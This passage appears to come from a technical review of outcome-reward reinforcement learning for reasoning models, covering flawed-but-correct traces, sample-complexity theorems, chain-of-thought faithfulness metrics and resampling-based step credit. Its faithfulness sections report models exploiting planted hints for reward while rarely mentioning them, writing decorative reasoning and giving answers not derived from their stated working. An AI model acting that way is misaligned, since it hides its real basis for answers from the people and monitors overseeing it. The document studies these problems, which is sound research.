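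Yeadon and colleagues define errors more narrowly, counting a step as an error if it makes a false claim, but not merely because a proof is missing. By that standard, a model that checks three cases and correctly concludes that n² + n is always even has made no error, while Mang and colleagues would count this as an overgeneralization. Many of the 34 neglected preconditions reported by Mang and colleagues might not count as errors either.

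Studies also disagree about whether to count abandoned ideas and corrected mistakes. Mang and colleagues tell their judge to ignore mistakes that the model itself corrects. Yeadon and colleagues don't count a failed approach as an error if the model drops it, but they do count any false claim made along the way. The choice can change the totals a lot, because most errors in long traces play no part in deriving the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which steps serve as premises for later ones and found that this was true of about 89 percent of erroneous steps.

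Annotators agree even less about which step is wrong. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators graded 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 86 percent of the time on whether a trace contained an error, but only 43 percent of the time on exactly where the first error was. Withholding credit from individual steps requires locating the error, and even trained physicists often disagree about where it is.

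For credit assignment, the most important question is whether the flaw helped, and none of these counts measure that. Over many traces, the reward consistently reinforces a flaw only if it raises the chance of success, as the false claim about squares or a well-aimed guess does. The share of correct traces with a flaw is therefore not the share of reward that reinforces bad reasoning. To measure the latter, researchers would have to rerun the model from just before and just after each flawed step and compare how often it succeeds.

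## Does training on answers correct bad reasoning by itself?

The evidence is mixed. Sound reasoning reaches right answers more often than flawed reasoning does, so over many traces it earns more reward and should gradually displace flawed reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalized this argument as a theorem about GRPO and supported it with experiments in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. But when Ding and colleagues followed a model through training, its accuracy rose while the share of its right answers that had flawed reasoning hardly changed.

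### Why sound traces should win

In the theorem, a trace counts as sound if its reasoning is logically accurate and complete, and as flawed otherwise. Suppose a fraction p of the model's traces for some question are sound. Sound traces reach the right answer with probability a, and flawed ones with probability b. Wen and colleagues assume that a is greater than b, that the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, and that groups are large enough for the group mean and standard deviation to be close to their long-run values.

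The average reward is then

m = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The standard deviation s is √(m(1 − m)). Sound traces earn a on average and flawed traces earn b, so their average advantages are

sound: (a − m) ÷ s = (1 − p)(a − b) ÷ s

flawed: (b − m) ÷ s = −p(a − b) ÷ s

If a is greater than b, the first number is positive and the second is negative, whatever p is. GRPO therefore makes sound traces more likely even if they are rare at the start. Wen and colleagues conclude that p keeps rising. They also expect training to raise a and lower b, which would make p rise faster.

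Suppose 20 percent of traces are sound, a is 0.9 and b is 0.3. The average reward is then 0.42, and the standard deviation is 0.49. Sound traces get an average advantage of +0.97, and flawed ones get −0.24.

The proof doesn't depend on what "sound" means, so it works for any property that correlates with right answers. Wen and colleagues replace "sound" and "flawed" with "long" and "short" to explain why the responses of DeepSeek's R1-Zero model grew longer during training. If long traces reach the right answer more often than short ones, GRPO favors length, whether or not the extra text is any good.

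### Testing the assumption with numbers

Now suppose the model has memorized the answer, so flawed traces succeed 95 percent of the time, and the other numbers stay the same. The average reward rises to 0.94. Sound traces now get −0.17 and flawed ones get +0.04, so training makes sound reasoning less likely.

This reversal can happen only if sound traces sometimes earn no reward. A complete and valid derivation always ends in the right answer, but it can still go unrewarded if the answer key is wrong or the checking program doesn't recognize the form of the answer. With a perfect key and checker, a would be 1, so the signs could never flip. The advantages would only shrink toward zero as b approached 1.

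The assumption that a is greater than b is usually safe, partly because every wrong answer, apart from marking errors, comes from a flawed trace. The theorem therefore compares sound traces with a group that contains all of the model's failures. Comparing them with the flawed traces that reach the right answer would be more informative.

The first example, where b is 0.3, shows the difference if we split its flawed traces into two kinds. A quarter of them use a shortcut that works 80 percent of the time. The rest are muddled and succeed about 13 percent of the time, so the overall success rate for flawed traces is still 0.3.

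| Kind of trace | Share of all traces | Success rate | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 90% | +0.97 |
| Flawed, with the shortcut | 20% | 80% | +0.77 |
| Flawed, muddled | 60% | 13% | −0.58 |

All of the theorem's assumptions hold here, and so does its conclusion that flawed traces as a whole become less likely. Yet training reinforces the shortcut almost as strongly as sound reasoning. Training also reinforces any other kind of flawed trace that succeeds more often than the group average, which is 42 percent here.

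The shortcut keeps a positive advantage until the average reward rises to match its own. Suppose that training removes all the muddled traces and leaves equal numbers of sound and shortcut traces. The average reward is then 0.85, and the advantages are +0.14 for sound traces and −0.14 for the shortcut. Training now corrects the flaw, but much more weakly than it first reinforced it. If the shortcut worked as often as sound reasoning, training would never correct it.

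Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a model has picked up biases in pretraining that happen to give right answers, because GRPO could then reinforce those biases. They suggest that such cases may need human feedback or learning from traces from another policy.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches similar conditions by studying models that write down their thoughts while judging whether a solution succeeds. It examines when training on the verdict alone forces those thoughts to carry information about individual steps. The guarantee weakens if the judge can predict the outcome without examining the steps, if its verdicts remain inaccurate, or if success depends only loosely on whether the steps are correct. The last problem occurs in the shortcut example, where a trace can contain a bad step and still usually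 succeed.

### Sound solutions in 1,024 attempts

The experiments by Wen and colleagues came from a dispute over whether RLVR teaches models anything new. Researchers often measure a model by Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Yue and colleagues had reported in 2025 that trained models do better on one attempt, but that their base models catch up and often overtake them when K is large. They concluded that training only helps a model find, in fewer attempts, solutions it could already produce.

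Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the base model's late successes were flukes. They therefore defined CoT-Pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts has both a right answer and sound reasoning. If D of G sampled traces meet both conditions, the estimate is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K) ÷ C(G, K)

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. The fraction is the chance that K traces drawn from the sample include none of the D good ones.

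They compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR on mathematics. The base model caught up on ordinary Pass@K as K grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every K up to 1,024. The lead was larger on the 2025 AIME, which appeared after the base model's training data ended, so the base model could not have memorized its answers.

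The new measure filters out traces like this one from the base model. In the problem, each corner of an octagon is colored red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation puts every blue corner where a red one had been. The model counted the colorings that work with two, three and four blue corners, and got 20, 40 and 46. The true counts are 28, 56 and 22. Both sets add up to 106, so the model got the right probability, 115/256, from three wrong numbers. It may already have had the answer and adjusted the working to match, although with so many attempts at each question a few coincidences are likely.

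The trained model had less of an advantage on two easier sets, MATH-500 and AMC23, since the base model could already solve most problems within a few attempts. It had no advantage on Minerva. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers, whereas Minerva includes many physics problems and answers in other forms. They also claim gains on coding tasks in the ICLR 2026 version of the paper.

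These results depend on an automated judge, the 8-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. It checked each trace three times, and Wen and colleagues reported results for traces that passed at least one check, at least two, or all three. Requiring a trace to pass all three greatly reduces false passes if the judge's errors are independent, but a judge that misses a flaw once may well miss it in every check.

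Wen and colleagues also reviewed verdicts on some of the hardest problems by hand, and report that at least one of the three rules gave the right verdict in every case they studied. This is a weak test because whenever the checks disagree, the strictest rule rejects the trace and the most lenient accepts it, so one of them has to be right.

A lenient judge probably doesn't explain the trained model's lead. At K = 1,024, a question counts as solved if the judge wrongly passes even one solution, and this would mostly help the model that has more correct answers with flawed reasoning. A bigger concern is that the judge may be too strict about presentation, since it is instructed to look for missing steps and incomplete justification as well as errors. If the trained model writes out its solutions more fully, some of its lead could come from more complete explanations rather than more valid reasoning.

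Even with a perfect judge, CoT-Pass@K would not show whether flawed reasoning becomes less common. It measures only whether at least one of K solutions is sound, so a model can pass at K = 1,024 even if the other 1,023 traces all reach the right answer through flawed reasoning.

To test this more directly, Wen and colleagues repeated the training and tracked the share of each question's right answers that had sound reasoning. The average share rose from the first steps of training and kept rising, both on questions the base model had solved at least once in 64 attempts and on those it had not. CoT-Pass@K scores on the 2024 AIME improved within 20 training steps.

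This is the best evidence that training on answers improves reasoning by itself, but the improvement was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet the judge still found flaws in a substantial fraction of those answers. By then, most groups on these questions contained only correct answers and produced no update, so only questions the model still got wrong could expose the remaining flaws.

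### Why the flawed share can stay at 30 percent

Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO-Math problems and used Qwen3-32B to look for flaws in its reasoning. Accuracy improved steadily, but about 30 percent of the traces with correct answers contained flawed reasoning throughout training. Since the number of traces with correct answers grew, the model produced more of these flawed traces at the end of training than at the beginning.

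This is consistent with the theorem, which is about the share of sound traces among all traces. Ding and colleagues measured the share of flawed traces among those with right answers. Suppose that out of 100 traces, 28 are sound, 12 are flawed positives and 60 have wrong answers. After training, 56 are sound, 24 are flawed positives and 20 have wrong answers. Sound traces have doubled, which fits the theorem, and accuracy has risen from 40 to 80 percent. But flawed positives have doubled too, so they still make up 30 percent of the right answers.

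In this example, b, the share of flawed traces that reach the right answer, rises from 17 percent (12 of 72) to 55 percent (24 of 44). Wen and colleagues expected b to fall. But a model can increase its reward either by replacing flawed traces with sound ones or by reaching the right answer more often through flawed ones, and the reward doesn't favor the first route over the second.

The two training runs are harder to reconcile, because Wen and colleagues also measured the share of sound reasoning among right answers and found that it rose. They used a larger, general-purpose model and a different judge, and either could explain the difference. The results may also differ because of how the shares were averaged. Wen and colleagues calculated the share for each question and then averaged over questions. If Ding and colleagues pooled all correct traces, their figure also depends on which questions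 the model gets right.

For example, with the same invented totals as before, the model might make 60 attempts at easier questions and 40 at harder ones.

| Questions | Right answers before | Flawed before | Right answers after | Flawed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 36 | 9 (25%) | 60 | 12 (20%) |
| Harder | 4 | 3 (75%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| All | 40 | 12 (30%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |

Reasoning improves on both easier and harder questions, but the overall share of right answers with flawed reasoning stays the same, because more of the right answers now come from harder questions, where flaws are more common.

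Ding and colleagues also grouped questions by how often a model solved them, using a low success rate as a stand-in for an early stage of learning. Flawed positives were most common on the questions with the lowest success rates and much rarer on those the model usually solved. They describe flawed positives as stepping stones that help a model reach its first right answers before it can produce sound solutions. Similarly, training reinforces the shortcut in the earlier example while the average is low and discourages it later.

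But grouping different questions at one moment doesn't show how the model's reasoning on a single question changes over time, because some questions may be easy to solve soundly from the start. To find out whether reasoning improves on individual questions while the overall flawed share stays at 30 percent, researchers would have to follow the same questions through training and report the flawed share for each. Ding and colleagues interpret the flat share as a sign that training doesn't easily move the model away from unreliable reasoning. In their preliminary trial, penalizing flawed positives raised the model's eventual accuracy.

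### How many traces would it take?

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, learning from answers alone doesn't take vastly more traces than learning from rewards for each step. This matters because, even where the reward favors good steps, learning from answers alone could be impractical if it took too many traces.

They consider a fixed collection of traces in which each step has a reward, but the learner sees only the total for each trace. The learner fits a model that assigns a score to every step, choosing the scores so that they add up as closely as possible to the observed totals. It can then use those scores in place of the missing step rewards. With N traces of H steps each, the error in the estimated average reward of a new policy is at most proportional to

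H^(3/2) × √(C × L ÷ N)

Here L grows with the logarithm of the number of scoring models considered, and C measures coverage, which is explained below. If C and L stay the same, N must grow with H³ to keep the error fixed, so doubling the length of the traces requires at most about eight times as many traces. Jia and colleagues are referring to this polynomial growth when they call outcome supervision no harder statistically than process supervision, "up to polynomial factors in horizon" (the horizon is the number of steps).

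The coverage number C compares the new policy with the one that produced the traces. For each situation and possible next step, there is a ratio between the probability that the new policy reaches that situation and takes that step and the same probability for the old policy. C is the largest of these ratios. If the new policy plays a certain move from a certain position in 20 percent of its games, and the old one did so in 1 percent, C is at least 20. To guarantee that the learner ends up with a good policy, Jia and colleagues assume that C is bounded for every policy the learner might choose.

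In chess, this can be a mild assumption, because many sequences of moves lead to the same position. The old policy may have reached a position often even if it never played the exact game that the new one plays. But for a language model, every earlier word is part of the situation, so once two traces differ, they never reach the same situation again. By the last step, the ratio for a situation and step is the ratio for the whole trace. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each step of some trace, the ratio is about 1,000 after 10 steps and about 10^30 after 100, which makes C too large for the guarantee to be useful.

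The problem is less severe in practice than this calculation suggests. A network can treat similar steps alike, which makes the effective number of situations much smaller. GRPO also collects new traces as the model changes, so it never has to learn a very different policy using only data from an old one. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) study learners that collect their own traces in this way in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*. They again find that the number of traces needed grows with H³ and with a coverage number, this time for the best dataset anyone could have collected.

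They also show that learning from the total reward alone can be much harder otherwise. They construct a problem with two steps in which the reward depends on d unknown quantities. The number of attempts needed grows roughly with d² if the learner sees a reward for each step, but exponentially with d if it sees only the total. Since the problem has only two steps, the difficulty doesn't come from the length of the trace.

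Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, also finds that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the length of the trace. He assumes that each step blurs the difference between good and bad earlier steps, so the final outcome carries less information about steps further back. In his example of a 50-stage semiconductor line, where each stage preserves 85 percent of the signal, 10,000 finished wafers are enough to assess only about the last 47 stages. By the same formula, assessing a stage 100 steps from the end would take about 57 million wafers. Emadi notes that the result by Jia and colleagues does not apply to his setting because coverage worsens exponentially with length.

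How far this applies to reasoning depends on whether the effects of early mistakes fade over later steps. If a model misreads 100 feet of fence as 120 in its first line, every later line may carry the error forward, and the error will then show in the final answer as clearly as a mistake in the last line would. An early mistake whose effects fade is difficult to detect, but it also has little effect on whether the answer is right.

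Guo (2026) claims a smaller gap in the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*. The claim is that learning to check n-step traces from final answers takes about n ÷ log n times as many examples as learning from step labels, or nearly seven times as many for 20 steps. This applies to training a verifier, not the model that writes the traces, and the proof doesn't establish it. In fact, the sample sizes derived in the proof are larger with step labels than without them.

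The positive results from Jia, Chen and their colleagues also leave out errors that more data can't fix. In their theorems, the step rewards add up to the outcome reward, so both kinds of supervision define the same goal, a high total reward. Labels for valid steps define a different goal, because they would penalize the false claim in the lucky fence trace even though that trace earns full reward.

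## Does training on answers make the written reasoning faithful?

Training on answers does not reliably make the written reasoning faithful. An outcome reward is the same whether a model works out its answer in the text or gets the answer some other way and writes plausible text to go with it. In experiments so far, this training has made the answer depend more on the text in some tasks and less in others.

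### Two routes to the same reward

A model can still see the question when it writes its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) therefore distinguishes two routes from the question to the answer, one through the reasoning trace and one direct.

The training update doesn't distinguish between them. The log-probability of everything the model writes has two parts:

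log P(trace and answer | question) = log P(trace | question) + log P(answer | question, trace)

After a success, training makes both the trace and the answer more likely. The right answer becomes more likely given the question and the trace together, regardless of which one the network uses. If the model gets better at answering directly from the question, its reward rises just as much as if it had learned to use the trace better.

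The reward does favor reaching the answer through the written reasoning when that succeeds more often. This must happen when a task is too long for the network to do in a single step. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of work before each token. Writing down an intermediate result lets it continue from there. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a task of this kind. The model sees a starting point and a jumbled list of links that form two separate chains, and has to name the last point on the chain that contains the starting point. The paper shows that its transformer can't produce the answer in a single step but can find it by writing out the chain one link at a time.

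Whether a task forces a model to use its written reasoning depends on the model as well as the task. For example, a model that has memorized the answer to the fence problem, 625, can skip the working that a model new to the problem would need.

### Forty puzzles

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of how outcome rewards affect this link. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small instruction-following model with no previous RLVR training, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that a program can mark. They mostly chose tasks the model could already solve some of the time. For each task they used GRPO with 20,000 examples, eight traces per question and up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

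They measured two properties of the traces before and after training. The first is Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR). To calculate it, they cut the trace after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability p(k) of the answer it gave after the full trace. They then compare p(k) with p(T), the probability after all T tokens, and average over every possible cut:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p(k), p(T))

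JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. In bits, it runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a model gives 625 a 2 percent chance throughout the first 60 percent of the sound fence trace, and a 98 percent chance after it writes that the area peaks at x = 25. The divergence is about 0.86 before that line and zero after it, so CIR is about 0.52. In the decorative trace, the probability is 98 percent from the start, so CIR is zero.

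The second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether a reader can recover the answer from the trace alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the trace and give the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if GPT-4o-mini reaches the same answer both times and 0 if it doesn't. Deleting 625 from the sound trace leaves "25 × 25 =", which is easy to finish. The decorative trace contains the same words, so it gets the same SR. A trace can therefore have an SR of 1 even if the model didn't use it.

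CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end of training, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, meaning the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote anything. On Futoshiki, a number puzzle, the trained model's entire reasoning was that the player needs to find the correct number for each cell. A different model, Llama-3.2-3B, ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its instructions.

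Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63 percent of the tasks where accuracy improved less. Across all tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (rank correlation 0.57), but their correlation with gains in CIR was only 0.17, which could easily be chance.

The 50-point line isn't sharp. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest problems in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, accuracy rose by 45 points, from 11 to 56 percent, while CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. But a trace can improve on both measures and still be wrong. One of these problems asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. The region is a square with a diagonal of 3, so its area is 4.5. Before training, the model wrote a vague plan. Afterwards it wrote a longer, more concrete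 trace, but one that was a flawed positive. It calculated intersections, described the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and got 4.5.

The 1.5B version of Qwen2.5 ended with low scores on both measures for most tasks. With the 7B version, SR generally rose, although CIR still ended near zero on some tasks. All these models are small by current standards and their traces are short, so the counts of 19 and 17 may not carry over to large reasoning models.

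### Where the model starts

Tasks that began with low scores tended to end with low scores. The rank correlation between initial and final scores, which would be 1 if the tasks stayed in the same order, was 0.40 for CIR and 0.62 for SR. This suggests that if a model doesn't use its reasoning on a task before training, training on answers tends not to change that.

The correlation doesn't prove that the starting point is the cause. Some puzzles may be easy for a network to answer without writing out its reasoning, and on those the text would have no effect on the answer before or after training. Yu and colleagues found some support for this by training another set of models to answer immediately, keeping everything else the same. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models that wrote out their reasoning finished about 5 points less accurate, on average, than those that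 answered directly. On tasks where at least one of the scores had ended high, writing out the reasoning raised accuracy by 18 points.

But the text could have been useful even on some of the tasks where it was idle. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks with CIR and SR near zero and, before reinforcement learning, trained the model to imitate worked solutions from a stronger model, o3-mini. They trained it on the reasoning only and left out the final answers. These are the approximate scores after reinforcement learning:

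| Worked solutions | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also improved with the worked solutions. It leveled off at about 30 percent without them and reached roughly 50 to 63 percent with the larger sets. So reaching the answer through the written reasoning would have earned more reward on these tasks all along, but training on answers hadn't taught the model to do that. GRPO can reinforce only what the model already writes some of the time. If all the model's traces for a matrix puzzle are vague plans, there is no careful working to reinforce.

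This experiment is stronger evidence that the starting point matters than the correlation is, because the researchers changed the starting point directly. But the worked solutions taught the model how to solve the puzzles as well as how to write about them, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning to use the written reasoning from the effect of that reasoning becoming more useful.

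### Adding the measures to the reward

Yu and colleagues also tried rewarding the two properties directly, without any worked solutions. They added either CIR or SR to the outcome reward, with a weight of 1 in the version that worked best. To save computation, they calculated CIR at ten cuts instead of at every token. Each added reward raised both measures, and final accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. In extra runs with the CIR reward, however, accuracy rose more slowly at first. The added rewards didn't reliably help on tasks the model could hardly ever solve, because these rewards contain no information about how to solve the tasks.

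A model could cheat on SR by repeating the question in the trace, so that the reader no longer needs to see it separately. Yu and colleagues checked for this with a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

The traces became more specific, but not necessarily more correct. For example, one model trained with an added reward was asked to count the ones in the binary form of 102,202,527. It wrote a 25-digit binary number containing eight ones, then gave the count as 16. The correct binary form has 27 digits, 17 of them ones. The model's count is close to the correct one but far from the eight ones it wrote, so it probably didn't get the count from the digits it wrote.

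### Do models mention the hints they use?

Researchers can also test faithfulness by planting a hint in the prompt, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches its answer to B, the hint presumably caused the switch, and researchers can check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hints on multiple-choice questions. As Young (2026) summarizes it in *Lie to Me*, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Outcome-based reinforcement learning raised these rates only modestly before they leveled off. A model that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

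The percentages depend heavily on the test. Earlier in 2025, Chua and Evans reported in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that R1 described the influence of a cue 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Young got 75 percent for R1. He attributes the gap between his result and Anthropic's to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model.

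Young tested 12 open-weight models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026, and found that the rate at which they acknowledged hints ranged from 40 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged stolen answer keys 79 percent of the time but a claim about their own previous answer only 36 percent of the time. Results also depended on how acknowledgment was judged. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that Qwen3.5-27B had acknowledged the hint in 68 percent of cases, while a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 99 percent.

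These rates are for the reasoning trace, but users often see only the final response. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. In 55 percent of them, the trace mentioned the hint but the final response did not.

Comparing finished models doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards, because the models also differ in their data and other training. Jia, Benton and Easley followed models during training. They trained a 1B model on arithmetic problems with a hint that was right 75 percent of the time. Its accuracy settled near 75 percent, about what copying the hint would give, and it followed wrong hints more and more often, seldom mentioning them. They also changed the hint's value, sometimes in the prompt and sometimes in the trace, and measured how far each change shifted the answer. As training went on, changing the prompt increasingly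 affected the answer more than changing the trace did.

That setup rewarded the shortcut. In another run, Jia, Benton and Easley trained a 7B model on DAPO-Math without hints and added wrong hints only during testing. Among the traces that followed a wrong hint, the share that mentioned it fell as training progressed. This is more worrying because the reward had never favored hiding anything. The researchers also changed the training update to make the answer depend more on the trace, which made models mention the hints more often.

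The modest gains in Anthropic's study and the losses here may both be real. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that RLVR makes traces more informative to an outside monitor only with some training data. When it does, the output also becomes more concentrated and the model attends more to the prompt, but its answers don't depend more on the trace.

Researchers also disagree about whether a trace is unfaithful if it leaves out a hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the trace may only be incomplete, since an unmentioned hint can still affect the answer through the text of the trace. They found such effects in small and medium-sized models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, sampling 16 traces instead of one raised the chance that at least one mentioned it to about 90 percent for one model, but the chance stayed below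 50 percent for two others. More samples barely raised this chance when the hint was in metadata or was a visual mark.

Omitting a hint may be harmless, which limits what such tests can prove. But a model that mentions a hint once in 16 attempts can't be relied on to mention it in any single trace, which may be all a reader has. Training also rewards each trace separately.

### Used and decorative steps

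A whole trace can affect the answer even if most of its steps don't. Zhao and colleagues test each step by altering its numbers and measuring the change in the model's confidence. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the earlier steps altered too, then score the step by the average size of the two changes. The second test can detect the effect of a step that repeats earlier information, because the model can no longer get that information from the earlier steps.

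They counted a step as decorative if it scored 0.005 or less. By that measure, nearly 60 percent of Qwen3.6-35B's steps on MATH were decorative, as were nearly 30 percent of Nemotron3-Super-120B's. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations. In a smaller model's traces on AIME problems, only 6.4 percent of steps scored above 0.3. The steps the model used were mixed in with decorative ones, so a monitor can't find them by reading only one part of the trace.

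To check the scores, Zhao and colleagues deleted steps from Nemotron's traces and had it answer again. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when they removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps but quickly lost accuracy when they removed the highest-scoring ones, so the scores do give some information about which steps matter. The study doesn't show that outcome rewards created the decorative steps, because it didn't compare the same models before and after reinforcement learning.

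The scores probably understate the importance of steps that set up later work. A model asked for an answer right after "y = 50 − x" may be equally unsure of the answer whether that line is right or wrong, since it hasn't yet found the area. The equation would then look decorative even though everything after it depends on it. This may partly explain why later steps tend to get higher scores. Any method that gives credit to single steps could also penalize the setup or reward text that the model ignored.

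### What cutting a trace can show

If a model gives the same answer after someone cuts its trace, it didn't need the missing text, but it may still have used it. A model might be able to recall the answer 625 but copy it from the last line when it has the full trace. Cutting the trace wouldn't reveal the copying, but changing the number in the last line to 600 would.

CIR also depends on where in the trace the model solves the problem. If the model solves the fence problem in the first tenth of its trace and uses the rest to check its work, CIR falls from 0.52 to about 0.09, even though the first tenth determined the answer. This probably doesn't explain the CIR of one-sentence Futoshiki traces, but it would be a serious problem when applying CIR to models that write thousands of tokens of checks.

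A changed answer can also mislead, because cutting the reasoning changes its form as well as its content. *Why2Speak* (2026), which trains models to choose between acting and abstaining, finds that the effects of disturbing a trace come mostly from its format. A model can therefore come to depend on having some reasoning present without depending on its content. In that study, a reward based on the raw effect of such disturbances failed to make the reasoning more faithful. The CIR reward used by Yu and colleagues is open to the same objection, since it doesn't compare the missing text with filler of the same length. Their gains in SR are harder to explain by format alone, because a reader can't recover an answer from filler.

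Testing faithfulness by removing the whole trace can rank models in the wrong order. Jia, Benton and Easley compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89 percent of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54 percent, yet blocking access to the trace changed Qwen's answers less. This may be because the hint was still in the prompt, so a model that openly followed it could follow it again without the trace.

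## Can a step's contribution be measured by resampling?

Resampling can measure whether a step is useful, but not whether it is valid. Because a language model can restart from any point in its own text, researchers can run it several times from just before a step and several times from just after it, then compare how often it reaches the right answer. The difference estimates the step's advantage. This method doesn't need a value network or anyone to read the trace, but it takes a lot of computation.

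### Eight continuations from each point

Suppose the model continues a trace eight times from just before a step and gets three right answers, then eight times from just after the step and gets six. The step's credit is 6/8 − 3/8 = +0.375.

Luck affects both counts. If the true success rate at a point is p, an estimate from K continuations has a standard error (the typical size of its error) of

√(p(1 − p) ÷ K)

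With p = 0.5 and K = 8, the standard error of the estimate is 0.18. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.25.

In the slipped fence trace, the success rate rose from 0.25 to 0.40 after the equation y = 50 − x, rose to 0.90 after the line about the peak, and fell to 0 after the wrong multiplication. With eight continuations per point, the equation's estimated credit averages +0.15, with a standard error of 0.23. The estimate has the wrong sign about 18 percent of the time, and training then discourages a good step. The multiplication error gets −0.90 with a standard error of only 0.11, so it is easy to detect.

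A 50-step trace needs continuations from 50 points, because those sampled after one step also serve as those sampled before the next, and none are needed after the last step, where the trace's actual result is used instead. With eight continuations per point, the total is 400. Continuations from later points are shorter, so the 400 contain about as much text as 200 full traces.

Even this gives an imprecise estimate for an ordinary step. At a 50 percent success rate, the typical advantage of a step in a 50-step trace is about 0.07, so an error of 0.25 is more than three times as large. Reducing the error to 0.07 would take 100 continuations per point, or 5,000 for the trace. Still, 0.25 is half the noise in the credit GRPO assigns to a step, which includes chance variation from the whole trace. The estimates are also correct on average, however many continuations are used, so their errors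 tend to cancel over many traces.

### Better estimates than a value network

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaced PPO's value network with estimates from nine continuations of each step and left the rest of PPO unchanged. It used the continuations only to estimate values and trained the model on the original traces. The experiments used DeepSeekMath 7B and RhoMath 1.1B, with problems from MATH and from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems.

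Each method's value estimates were compared with the result of running 256 continuations from each step, which was treated as the true value. At best, the value network came within 0.05 of the true value 65 percent of the time, compared with 70 to 90 percent for resampling. Given five possible next steps sampled from the same point, the network picked the best one little more often than chance for most of training, even though it was well trained by a standard measure of fit. Its estimates were worse on later steps, perhaps because early steps look more like its training text.

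Most of the accurate estimates from resampling must come from points where the model nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. With nine continuations, the estimated success rate can only be a multiple of one ninth. If the true rate is 0.5, the closest possible estimates are 0.44 and 0.56, and both are off by more than 0.05.

VinePPO reached higher test accuracy than PPO, GRPO and the other methods tested, with both models and on both problem sets. Each training step took up to twice as long as PPO's with the 7B model and up to five times as long with the 1.1B model. But VinePPO needed fewer steps, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took with the 7B model and about a third with the 1.1B model. Accuracy also improved as Kazemnejad and colleagues raised the number of continuations from one to three to nine.

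This is good evidence that less noisy credit helps, since the two methods differed only in how they estimated values. It doesn't show that resampling is practical for current reasoning models, because the time savings are relative to PPO, which uses more compute than GRPO. The responses were also at most 1,024 tokens, and a 10,000-token trace would need resampling from more points, with longer continuations.

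VinePPO's results also help explain why GRPO works as well as it does. Most steps had an advantage close to zero, and in one example a single step determined whether the model would solve the problem. Running nine continuations from every step therefore uses most of the computation on steps that make little difference.

### Saving on continuations

Resampling at fewer points in a trace takes less computation. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides a trace into segments that needn't match sentences or ideas. A segment ends after a fixed number of tokens, or after a fixed number of low-probability tokens. The success rate is more likely to change at low-probability tokens, because the model could easily have written something else there.

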